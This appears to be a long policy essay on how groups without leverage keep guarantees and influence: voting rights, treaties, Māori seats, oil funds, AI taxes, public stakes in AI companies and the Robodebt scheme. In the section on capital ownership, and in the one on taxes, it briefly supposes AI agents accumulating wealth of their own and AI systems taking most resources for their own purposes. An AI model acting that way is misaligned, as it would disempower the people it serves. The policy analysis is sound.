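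Before 1993, women in Indian villages could vote but seldom led the councils that decide on wells and roads. Since then, India's constitution has reserved a third of council head positions for women, rotating the reserved positions among villages from one election to the next. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, studied 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Because chance determined which councils had to elect a woman as head, comparing them with the others shows the rule's effects.

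In West Bengal, drinking water accounted for 31 percent of women's complaints and 17 percent of men's, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. Councils there whose leadership was reserved for women invested in an average of nine more drinking water facilities than other councils. Women in West Bengal also raised roads more often than men did, and the reserved councils had better roads. In Rajasthan, where women raised roads less often than men did, reserved councils invested less in them. The women who led these councils therefore seem to have followed women's priorities rather than spending more on everything.

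Later work by Lori Beaman and colleagues found that women were more likely to win ordinary seats in places where the top position had been reserved for women twice in a row. No uprising of village women preceded the rule, so a guarantee doesn't always need a threat. But the national politicians who passed it were reserving other people's positions, and parliament did not pass a similar rule for its own seats until 2023.

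### Māori seats and a share of the salmon

New Zealand set aside four seats in parliament for Māori in 1867, while the colonial government was still fighting some Māori tribes over land. All Māori men could vote for these seats, while European men still had to meet a property requirement. But Māori would have had about 15 seats if seats had been allocated by population. Four members could not block the laws under which Māori lost most of their remaining land.

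New Zealand's parliament kept the number of Māori seats at four for over a century, even as the Māori population grew. Since 1975, Māori voters have been able to choose between a Māori and a general electoral roll, and since a reform in 1993 the number of seats has depended on how many choose the Māori roll. It rose to five in 1996 and has been seven since 2002. A simple majority in parliament could still abolish the seats. They have probably survived partly because major parties hoped to win them.

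In treaties signed in 1854 and 1855, tribes in what is now western Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" other citizens. About three-quarters of the area's people were Indigenous at the time, so the United States had good reason to negotiate. A century later, the tribes were a small minority and took around 5 percent of the catch. Commercial boats caught most of the salmon before the fish reached the tribes' rivers, and the state arrested tribal members for fishing.

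The federal government sued the state on the tribes' behalf. In *United States v. Washington* (1974), Judge George Boldt ruled that the treaty phrase "in common with" entitled the tribes to as much as half of the harvestable salmon, meaning those not needed for spawning. State officials and many fishermen defied the ruling, and the federal court ran much of the fishery for a time. The Supreme Court largely upheld the decision in 1979.

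The original promise had been easy to evade because the state could apply the same fishing rules to everyone, let the commercial fleet take nearly everything, and maintain that it was treating the tribes equally. A half share is easy to check, but whoever estimates the size of a salmon run and decides when fishing opens can make that half very small, so the tribes also needed a part in those decisions. They hired their own biologists and now set the fishing seasons jointly with the state. A country promised "fair access" to computing power would have the same problem as the tribes before 1974 if the supplier decided what was fair.

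A right to a fixed share of a resource doesn't stop the resource from shrinking. Dams, logging and construction have reduced many salmon runs, and half of a small run may not be worth much. The tribes went back to court over road culverts that block the salmon, and won an order requiring the state to replace hundreds of the culverts. The Supreme Court left the order in place in 2018 after a tied vote.

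### What the Amish won by asking to be left alone

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, decide community by community which technologies to accept. Most do without cars and grid electricity. They also regard looking after one another as a religious duty, so they object to insurance, including Social Security. In 1961, US tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused to pay the Social Security tax, and newspapers across the country took his side.

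Congress exempted self-employed Amish from the Social Security tax in 1965. To qualify, they must give up Social Security benefits, and their church must have existed since 1950 and provide for its own dependent members. The Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to an Amish employer in 1982, but Congress extended it in 1988 to cases where both employer and worker belong to such a church.

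Wisconsin fined three Amish fathers $5 each for taking their children out of school after eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court sided with the fathers because one or two more years of school would do little for the state and could seriously harm the Amish way of life. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the Court had not asked all the children what they wanted. A teenager who hoped to become an engineer would have been harmed by leaving school that early.

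The Amish had almost no leverage over Congress. They also generally avoid lawsuits, so a committee of outsiders led by a Lutheran pastor organized their defense. They won largely because their demands placed so little burden on other people (c was close to zero in the pension example's inequality).

Many people who refuse AI would have a weaker claim than the Amish. The Court wrote that a personal philosophy like Henry David Thoreau's would not have been enough, and Congress's 1950 cutoff excludes any newer group. Meeting their demands could also cost more. The Amish wanted the state to leave them alone, whereas a patient who wants to speak to a receptionist instead of a chatbot needs the clinic to keep paying one. Rights to have a person review an automated decision carry a similar cost.

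### How Black Southerners lost the vote

Since 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has prohibited states from denying anyone the vote because of race. During Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, federal troops and officials protected Black voters in the South, and Black Southerners gained school funding and civil rights laws. After the federal government withdrew that protection in 1877, white Southerners used violence and fraud to keep Black people from voting. From 1890, southern states also passed laws to keep them from voting.

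The new laws required voters to pay a tax, read a passage aloud or explain it to an official's satisfaction, but didn't mention race. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,300 in 1900. Cascio and Washington note that the share of Black people registered to vote across the South stayed below 10 percent for the next fifty years.

In 2012, the economist Suresh Naidu estimated the effects of voting restrictions by comparing neighboring counties across state borders where only one state had introduced them. Poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced turnout by 8 to 22 percent. The number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by 10 to 23 percent, with no significant change in white schools. Naidu calculated that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 percent.

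Southern landowners depended heavily on Black workers, much as the Dutch depended on Javanese villagers. This dependence gave the landowners a reason to take away Black workers' vote, because people without political power had to accept lower pay and worse schools. Black Southerners' labor did not protect their rights in 1890, and they regained those rights in 1965, when cotton growing depended less on their work. The federal government's willingness to act explains both changes better than the value of their labor does.

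The right to sue did not protect Black citizens' right to vote in Alabama. In 1903, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by Jackson Giles on behalf of more than 5,000 Black citizens of Montgomery. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a court order would achieve nothing if the white population was determined to stop them from voting, and that they should take their complaint to the political branches, even though Giles could not vote for anyone in those branches.

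### A treaty the government broke

The Lakota, a people of the northern Great Plains, had more leverage than most when they signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie in 1868. They and their allies had just fought the US Army and forced it to abandon a line of forts. The treaty reserved the Black Hills for them and barred the government from taking any of the land unless three-quarters of the adult men agreed.

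In 1874, an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills. Congress cut off the Lakota's food rations until they gave up the land, and the government collected signatures from about a tenth of the Lakota men. Congress took the Black Hills in 1877, eight years after the Fort Laramie treaty took effect.

The Lakota could not sue the United States over the treaty until Congress gave them permission in 1920. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land.

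Congress also had the legal power to break the Washington fishing treaties, a power the Supreme Court confirmed in 1903. But the state of Washington was the one violating those treaties, and the federal government had little to lose by enforcing them. In the Black Hills, the federal government was supposed to enforce the treaty but also wanted the gold.

### The Voting Rights Act since 2013

Congress wrote the Voting Rights Act to stop states from replacing each banned restriction with a new one. Places with a record of discrimination could not change any voting rule until they proved to the Justice Department or a federal court that the change would not leave minority voters worse off. This review, called preclearance, was automatic, so voters did not have to find a lawyer or lose an election before a change was reviewed.

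In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed federal approval to change their voting rules, because it relied on data from the 1960s and early 1970s. The formula had covered nine states and parts of six others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Voting Rights Act of 1965 at 60 Years* (2025). Congress could write a new formula, but it hasn't.

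Voters could still challenge a rule in court under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. A 2021 decision made it harder to challenge rules about how people vote, and on April 29, 2026, *Louisiana v. Callais* made it much harder to challenge electoral districts. Before *Callais*, challengers could win by showing that a map gave minority voters less opportunity to elect the candidates they preferred. They now need evidence that supports "a strong inference" of intentional racial discrimination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026).

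A state can reply that it drew the districts to help a party, a motive federal courts have allowed since 2019. The challengers must then rule out party politics as the explanation and produce another map that serves the state's partisan goals equally well. Most Black voters in the South support Democrats and most white voters support Republicans, so separating race from party is very difficult. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, called proof of a racial motive "nearly impossible".

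The majority reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment prohibits only intentional discrimination and that Black turnout now matches or exceeds that of other voters. It also worried that a political party could present partisan complaints about a map as complaints about race. But a guarantee that needs fresh evidence of abuse becomes harder to defend the better it works. The high turnout may be a result of the Voting Rights Act, and the majority itself acknowledged that challengers may struggle to find evidence of current discrimination because the Act has worked.

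A month after the ruling, Louisiana passed a map that eliminated one of its two majority-Black congressional districts (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). According to Bedillion's *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (2026), the ruling also undid a court victory that was supposed to bring special elections for Mississippi's supreme court under fairer maps.

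The effect on Congress has been smaller than many feared. After the November 2026 elections, the number of Black House members is due to fall from 63 to 60, partly because of ordinary retirements and campaigns for other offices, according to NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026). High Black turnout saved some seats. Shomari Figures won in a redrawn Alabama district where a lower court had said candidates preferred by Black voters would have "zero chance".

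The historian Gregory Downs has compared the loss of these protections to the end of Reconstruction (Russell, 2026, *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction*). The comparison fits the withdrawal of federal protection better than it fits voting, since Black Southerners can still vote and did so in large numbers in 2026. But a party may not have such a good year again soon, and states will redraw their districts after the 2030 census.

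Voters may also lose the ability to enforce what remains of the Act. Private individuals and groups have brought most of the lawsuits for decades, but some Republican officials now argue that only the US attorney general can sue, and one federal appeals court has agreed. That court ruled against private lawsuits under the section that lets disabled voters and those who can't read choose someone to help them. NPR's *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court left the ruling in place in June 2026. The ruling applies in seven states. The Supreme Court has not settled whether private groups can sue under Section 2. If they can't, enforcement will depend on each president's priorities.

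### What the lasting guarantees had in common

The table gives a rough judgment of each case. An outside enforcer is one that doesn't gain from breaking the guarantee, and an automatic rule works without a new decision or lawsuit each time.

| Guarantee | Outside enforcer | Automatic rule | Group could sue | Group had leverage at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington fishing treaties, 1854–55 | From the 1970s | From 1974 | Yes | Yes | Weak until 1974, up to half the catch since |
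| Māori seats, 1867 | No | From 1993 | Not to stop abolition | Some | Still in force |
| Fort Laramie treaty, 1868 | No | No | Not until 1920 | Yes | Broken in 1877 |
| Fifteenth Amendment, 1870 | Until 1877 | No | Yes, with little effect | Yes | Failed in the South until 1965 |
| Voting Rights Act, 1965 | Yes, but weaker since 2013 | Until 2013 | Yes, but now in dispute | Yes | Strong until 2013, much weaker by 2026 |
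| Amish exemptions, 1965 and 1972 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Very little | Still in force |
| Women's council posts in India, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly votes | Still in force |

Leverage helped most of these groups obtain a guarantee, but it was as common among the guarantees that failed as among those that held. The Lakota had just won a war, and both the Republican Party and southern landowners needed Black Southerners, yet the guarantees to both groups failed. Having an outside enforcer made more difference to whether a guarantee held. The Māori seats lasted without one, although for most of their history they gave Māori far less than an equal say.

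Automatic rules matter because a weak group can't defend the same protection every year. Preclearance made states justify a change before it harmed anyone, whereas a lawsuit can take longer than a legislator's term. The right to sue is a useful backup, but Giles had that right and lost anyway. There are only seven cases here, and the features often occur together, so we can't tell how much each feature contributes.

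Even the guarantees that failed gave later lawmakers and judges a legal basis to act. The Fifteenth Amendment gave Congress the authority to pass the Voting Rights Act 95 years later, and Boldt relied on treaties that the state had evaded for generations. A right that a group obtains while it has leverage may therefore be worth having on paper even if nobody enforces it yet, though later enforcement did not help the people who died before it came.

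Those later enforcers had reasons to act. In 1965, northern members of Congress had Black constituents, and television viewers across the country had seen police beat marchers in Selma, Alabama. A region that loses its leverage to AI could look for similar help from voters elsewhere, as long as those voters still have influence. If AI weakened nearly everyone's leverage at once, fewer outsiders could help.

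## Does owning a share of the wealth preserve influence?

Courts often enforce property rights even for people with no vote and little leverage, such as foreign shareholders, which makes property attractive as a safeguard. If AI lowers wages, people could hold shares in the companies that profit from AI, or receive dividends from a public fund.

Ownership can bring income, a vote on how the asset is run, and political influence, such as a mine owner's access to government ministers. People often get one of these without the others. A saver with an index fund receives income, but the fund's managers usually cast the votes. A German worker who sits on a company's board votes on its decisions but receives no dividend.

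### Landowners in the Industrial Revolution

The landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and firm control of politics, when canals and railways needed huge investments. Within one or two centuries, it had become a minor force. Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, takes this as a warning to anyone who expects to keep control of an AI economy by owning its capital.

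One of his reasons is that capital shifted from farmland to factories. Landowners could have invested in factories, but much of the growth came from new companies that needed little outside money. Index funds have the same weakness today, because they mostly hold established companies. Shareholders also know less about a business than its managers do, so they may own it without really controlling it.

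Millidge's most general reason is that small losses compound. If newcomers capture a fraction f of all wealth in each round of growth, the original owners' share after n rounds is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If the original owners lose 1 percent of their remaining share each round (f = 1 percent), they still have about 90 percent of what they started with after ten rounds, but if they lose 50 percent each round, they have only an eighth after three. Millidge thinks f is probably above 50 percent. His conclusion depends on f being large, because a small loss each round could take many generations to matter.

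The newcomers he worries about are AI agents that accumulate wealth of their own. One reader replied that if AI were fully loyal, owners would have managers who worked only for them, which no aristocrat ever had. But the newcomers could also be people at the AI frontier, and loyal AI would help them too.

The British aristocracy declined slowly. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the very richest Britons until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Some owned land that the new wealth depended on, such as coal seams or London streets. Landowners dominated the House of Commons until the 1880s and most cabinets until 1905, and the House of Lords could veto laws until 1911. This fits Millidge's own expectation that political power will outlast economic power.

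The aristocracy's political power rested on rules as well as wealth. Lords inherited their seats in Parliament. Until Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, tenants had to vote in public, so landlords could find out how they voted. Parliament gave many more men the vote in 1884, while cheap imported grain was cutting farm rents.

Ordinary shareholders are unlikely to have as much influence as large landowners once did. A duke with 50,000 acres could often choose the local member of Parliament, but nobody gains that kind of influence from ten shares in an AI company. Even if everyone held ten shares, they would need an organization to use them together.

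### Norway's fund

Norway discovered a major oil field in 1969. The state takes most of the profit, through a tax rate of 78 percent and its own stakes in the fields, and has put the money into a fund since 1996. The fund invests only abroad and is now worth more than 20 trillion kroner, or roughly $2 trillion. That is about $350,000 for each Norwegian, but nobody receives a check. The money goes into the government's budget under a simple rule:

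normal yearly withdrawal = 3 percent of the fund's value

Norway's government expects its fund to earn 3 percent a year after inflation, so the fund should last indefinitely if the government spends no more than that. At 20 trillion kroner, this rule allows it to spend about 600 billion a year, which pays for more than a fifth of the budget. The rule is a political guideline that a parliamentary majority could ignore, and the government spent more than 3 percent during the pandemic in 2020.

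Norwegians could already hold their government to such a rule when the oil arrived. They had had a parliament since 1814, and women as well as men had been able to vote since 1913. They also had experience with foreign investors. Early in the twentieth century, Norway began requiring many private companies to hand their hydropower plants to the state, free of charge, when their licenses expired. Abu Dhabi also has an enormous oil fund, but its ruling family controls it. Norwegians have a say over their fund because they can vote, a right they had before the fund existed.

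The fund has little control over the companies it invests in. In 2025, it voted its stake of about 1 percent in Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than three-quarters of the votes were in favor.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska saves part of its oil income too, but pays some of the proceeds directly to residents. Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, and it has paid a yearly dividend since 1982. State law sets out how to calculate each person's payment:

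dividend = ½ × 21 percent of the fund's net income over five years ÷ number of eligible residents

Most of Alaska's dividend payments have been between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less but that others found work because residents were spending more. Alaskans therefore seem to have kept whatever leverage their jobs gave them. A payment large enough to live on might have a different effect.

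For more than 30 years, Alaska paid the dividend as if it were automatic, and Alaskans defended it. When the state asked in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, 83 percent voted no. But oil prices collapsed in 2014, leaving the state with a deficit of billions of dollars. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

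State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, and lost in the Alaska Supreme Court in 2017. The state constitution generally forbids lawmakers from committing revenue to a purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment made an exception for putting oil money into the fund, but not for paying out the earnings. The legislature therefore has to approve each year's dividend, and the governor can veto it, regardless of the dividend formula.

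Voters then elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has still paid less than the formula in most years. In 2025 it paid $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. Economists at the University of Alaska calculated in 2016 that cutting the dividend would hurt poorer families more than the taxes they compared it with. Alaskans had votes, a popular program and a law on their side, but the legislature also needed the money for schools and roads.

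Norway's method builds public savings, while Alaska's pays people sooner. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds a similar trade-off in a model of an automated economy. Paying tax revenue straight back to households reduced inequality most but left the public with no savings. Putting it into a fund brought more of the economy into domestic ownership but did less to reduce inequality in the near term.

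### Alaska Native corporations

In the late 1960s, oil companies wanted to build a pipeline from Alaska's Arctic coast, but Alaska Natives had unresolved claims to much of the state, which gave them a lot of leverage. In 1971, Congress settled the claims by granting them about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. The land and much of the money went to 12 regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations, and roughly 80,000 Alaska Natives became their shareholders. In return, Congress ended their other land claims and their aboriginal hunting and fishing rights.

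Most shareholders received 100 shares in their regional corporation, and they elect its board. The law barred them from selling these shares until 1991. Many feared that outsiders would then buy up the shares, and with them the land, so in 1987 Congress extended the ban but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The regional corporations must also share 70 percent of their timber and mineral income with one another, which helps those with poor land.

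Russia's experience in the 1990s suggests the ban was wise. The government gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies and allowed people to sell them. Many sold cheaply because they needed cash, and managers and a few investors gained control of much of the economy.

The Alaska Native corporations also gave their owners political influence. When Senator Lisa Murkowski lost her party's primary in 2010 and ran as a write-in candidate, Native corporations put more than $1 million into a group supporting her, and she won. But the corporations' finances have been uneven, with one regional corporation filing for bankruptcy in 1986, and Alaska Natives are still poorer on average than other Alaskans. People born after 1971 received shares only if they inherited them, were given them, or belonged to a corporation whose shareholders voted to issue more. A settlement for people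 who lose work to AI would also have to specify what their children get.

### Workers on German boards

German workers can get a say in how their company is run without owning any of it. Companies with more than 500 employees generally have to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Above 2,000 employees, workers get half the seats, but the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, breaks ties.

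Until 1994, many smaller stock corporations also had to reserve a third of the seats for workers. A reform that August exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for existing ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared corporations founded shortly before and after the change. They used companies that the reform didn't affect to account for differences between older and younger firms.

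Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that giving workers seats on company boards raised the stock of buildings, machines and other fixed capital by roughly 40 to 50 percent, although owners might have been expected to invest less if workers could claim part of the return. The companies also outsourced less. Neither wages nor workers' share of the income clearly rose. Worker representatives, a minority on the board, seem to have influenced some decisions without shifting money from owners to workers.

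These results are only mildly encouraging for workers who fear AI. Worker directors might resist replacing staff with an outside AI service, as they seem to have resisted outsourcing, but they did not reduce spending on machines. The right to board seats also depends on the number of employees. If a company with 600 workers replaced 200 of them with AI, it could fall below the threshold and no longer have to give the rest any seats.

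### Taxes on AI

Taxes could give people a share of AI income without making them owners. Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how that revenue would shrink. *Position*, the paper that proposes a token tax, restates their result:

maximum wage-tax revenue as a share of GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here, α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxes discourage work. If ε is 0.5, a value invented for illustration, the most a government could collect falls from 46 percent of GDP when capital gets 40 percent of income to under 10 percent when capital gets 90 percent. No government collects anything close to these maximums, but the decline as capital's share rises still matters.

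As wages shrink, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A consumption tax reaches people who live on capital when they spend, and it doesn't discourage investment. If AI systems eventually took most resources for their own purposes, a consumption tax wouldn't reach those resources, and governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best yearly rate for that tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 percent.

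A token tax is a consumption tax on tokens, the small units AI companies bill for. At a rate of 10 percent, a provider would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charges. Because an AI company could underreport its token counts, cloud companies would check them. *Position* acknowledges that the less intrusive checks don't work reliably yet, so auditors would need access to the models' inner workings. Companies could also avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers.

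Like Korinek and Lockwood, *Position* proposes taxing only final customers, so that the tax doesn't discourage businesses from investing. A bank that replaced its call center with AI would then pay no token tax, and most of the revenue would come from people who use AI themselves, some of whom might no longer be able to afford it. A general sales tax would be easier to collect and would also cover what the bank's customers buy elsewhere.

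Taxing AI companies' profits is harder because capital moves abroad much more easily than workers do (*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026). Data centers are easier to tax, at least once they are built. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. It also notes that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other bills can require 60 votes in the Senate. A later majority could repeal an AI tax in the same way.

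### Public stakes in AI companies

In the United States, proposals for public ownership have come from the left, the White House and the industry. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The stock would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office. A yearly dividend of 5 percent would give each person in the country just over $1,000. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public.

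The bill would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But President Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies that same month, as Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'*. OpenAI has called for a public wealth fund that would include citizens with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated the idea that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their stock, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

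At the valuations behind Sanders's estimate, a stake of 5 percent instead of 50 in the same companies would be worth $700 billion and would pay about $100 a person at the same dividend rate. It would also be too small to outvote the other shareholders.

Even a 50 percent stake might not last. Fast-growing companies often pay shareholders little or nothing because they reinvest their profits. If the AI companies paid nothing, the fund would have to sell 5 percent of its shares every year to pay the public's dividend. Its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 24 percent after 14 years, and the public would lose votes with each sale.

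A stake also gives the government a reason to protect the companies' profits. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want public investment as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Citizens could become less willing to support rules that would reduce their dividends. Whoever appoints the fund's commissioners would also gain a great deal of influence over AI, which is a risk if the president already has too much power.

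### Depending on the state

Taxes and public funds would both make people more dependent on the government. Kulveit and colleagues warn of this danger and think redistribution may only move the problem from the economy to the state.

The Alaskan court case supports this objection, since residents could not force the state to follow its own formula. But Alaska cut the dividend because the state was short of money, and has never abolished it. The danger is greater where a government can use payments to punish opponents. A constitutional right to an equal payment would make that harder if independent courts enforced it.

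Korinek and Lockwood mention another possibility, Universal Basic Capital, which would give individuals their own shares in AI companies. A government would find it harder to stop a dividend that companies paid directly to millions of shareholders. To avoid repeating what happened in Russia, the law could ban people from selling their shares, as it does for Alaska Native corporations. The shareholders would also need an organization to vote on their behalf, or managers could safely ignore them.

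### Countries with no AI company to tax

Sanders's bill would pay "everyone in America" but give nothing to people elsewhere, even though the companies also earn money abroad and trained their models on text from around the world. The table gives a rough judgment of what each proposal could do for people outside the US.

| Proposal | Vote over AI companies | Income for people in countries without AI companies |
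|---|---|---|
| Tax on the use of AI | None | Yes, but little where people spend little on AI |
| US public fund | Through US appointees | None |
| Universal Basic Capital | Possible, if shareholders organize | Only if the country that issues the shares includes them |
| National fund that buys foreign shares | Small | Yes, if the country has savings to invest |

A country can tax the use of AI even if it has no AI companies, but the tax may not raise much. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends $1 billion a year on foreign AI (these numbers are invented). A 10 percent tax would raise $100 million, or $2 per person. Taxing all consumption would raise much more, but people who have lost their wages and own no shares have little to spend. Korinek and Lockwood's plan of replacing wage taxes with consumption taxes works best where residents own enough capital to keep buying things.

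The United States might also retaliate. It has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, which fall largely on American companies. *Position* suggests that countries introduce token taxes together, so that no single country is an easy target.

A country without leading AI developers can still own part of them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, holds shares in most of the large American technology companies. A poor country could not save nearly as much to invest. Shares abroad are also safe only while the owner has good relations with the country where they are held. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. Few countries will ever give them such a reason, but a country that lived mainly on foreign dividends would have to be careful not to offend the governments that could stop the payments.

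## How can citizens and workers keep a say inside institutions that use AI?

Someone whose benefit claim a computer has wrongly refused needs a way to get that decision changed, even if their government has little to lose by ignoring them. A dividend from AI companies doesn't provide one. AI affects people's ability to influence an institution when it sets its rules, when they deal with it, when they appeal its decisions, when they leave it for a competitor and when they refuse to work for it.

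When an office automates, some of its rules become software settings, such as the risk score at which it opens a fraud investigation. A parliament may never vote on that score. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that laws written with AI could become too complex for people to follow without it. A clerk can notice that a form doesn't fit someone's life and do something about it, which software usually doesn't do.

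AI makes appeals easier to write, but the official who hears one may consult the same system that made the decision. Leaving an institution could also become easier if an AI agent can, for example, compare banks and move an account overnight. But people can't switch to another tax office, and if most employers screen applicants with the same model, an applicant rejected by one may be rejected by the others too. Staff who think a policy is wrong can object, leak it or work slowly, and an agency that automates their jobs removes that resistance.

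### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it failed people at nearly all these points. Unemployment and student benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only totals for longer periods, usually a year, so the scheme spread the total evenly:

assumed income per fortnight = yearly income ÷ 26

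In a hypothetical case, a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights, she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit. Averaged over the year, her $13,000 comes to $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 of income in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been overpaid by $200 in each of those 13 fortnights and to owe $2,600, although she actually owes nothing.

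Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay. According to ANU Reporter, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford found that among people on these benefits who had earnings, almost none earned the same amount throughout.

Before Robodebt, Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, already matched its records with the tax office's. Carney (2018), in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, explains that staff used to check a mismatch against payslips or ask the employer or bank, and that only 7 percent of mismatches led to a debt. Robodebt dropped this check and told recipients to explain the mismatch themselves. If they couldn't, Centrelink recorded a debt. Some of the alleged debts went back to 2010, and many employers had closed or wouldn't help. Many people paid because they assumed Centrelink was right.

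The law always required Centrelink to prove that it had overpaid someone in particular fortnights, and without that evidence there was no debt. The government nevertheless claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to Justice Beach's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). (An Australian dollar is worth roughly two-thirds of a US dollar.) Some people went without food, and some killed themselves.

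### What finally stopped it

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. Ministers expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

People who challenged their debts before a tribunal often won, but the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. Centrelink also chose not to appeal its losses, although an appeal could have produced a public ruling, and it kept using the same method on everyone else. Carney adds that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, never properly pressed the question of whether the scheme was legal. Welfare rights groups had the expertise to press it, but a public campaign could have put their funding at risk.

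In January 2019, Deanna Amato learned that the government had taken her whole tax refund of $1,709.87 to pay a Robodebt, as Information Age reported. Victoria Legal Aid took her case to the Federal Court. The government conceded the case in November, about a week before the hearing, according to The Canberra Times. The court's order confirmed that averages were not evidence of a debt and that Centrelink couldn't make people prove they owed nothing (InDaily's *Robo-debt should be legally dead* (2019)).

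A class action began the same month. It won a settlement of $112 million in 2021, on top of refunds the government had already promised. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge thought that probably nobody would have brought the case if the law firm hadn't agreed to be paid only if it won. A public inquiry then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. Those documents led to a further $475 million in compensation, which the court approved in June 2026. Robodebt has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

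The people targeted by the Robodebt scheme could vote and go to court, and the law was on their side, but stopping the scheme still took more than four years. When one of them won at a tribunal, the government gave up only that person's debt. It risked losing the whole scheme only if someone obtained a public ruling against it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to audit such systems, publication of important tribunal decisions, and more face-to-face help. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. But an opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that neither the framework nor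 the audit body existed yet.

That October, the Ombudsman criticized another automated system, which assesses older Australians for care. Human assessors could not change its result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review process for exceptional cases in January 2027.

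### The European right to a human decision

Europeans have had a right to human review since 2018 under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A national law can also authorize automation if it includes suitable safeguards.

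Laws that cover only decisions made "solely" by automated means leave a large gap, because an institution can avoid them by adding a person who clicks "approve". An Australian parliamentary committee used a wider definition in *Automated decision-making*, counting systems that recommend a decision or guide an official through the facts as well. European courts have narrowed the gap. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. That year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had dismissed drivers automatically and that its human review was little more than symbolic. Organizations backed the drivers' case, which few drivers could have fought alone.

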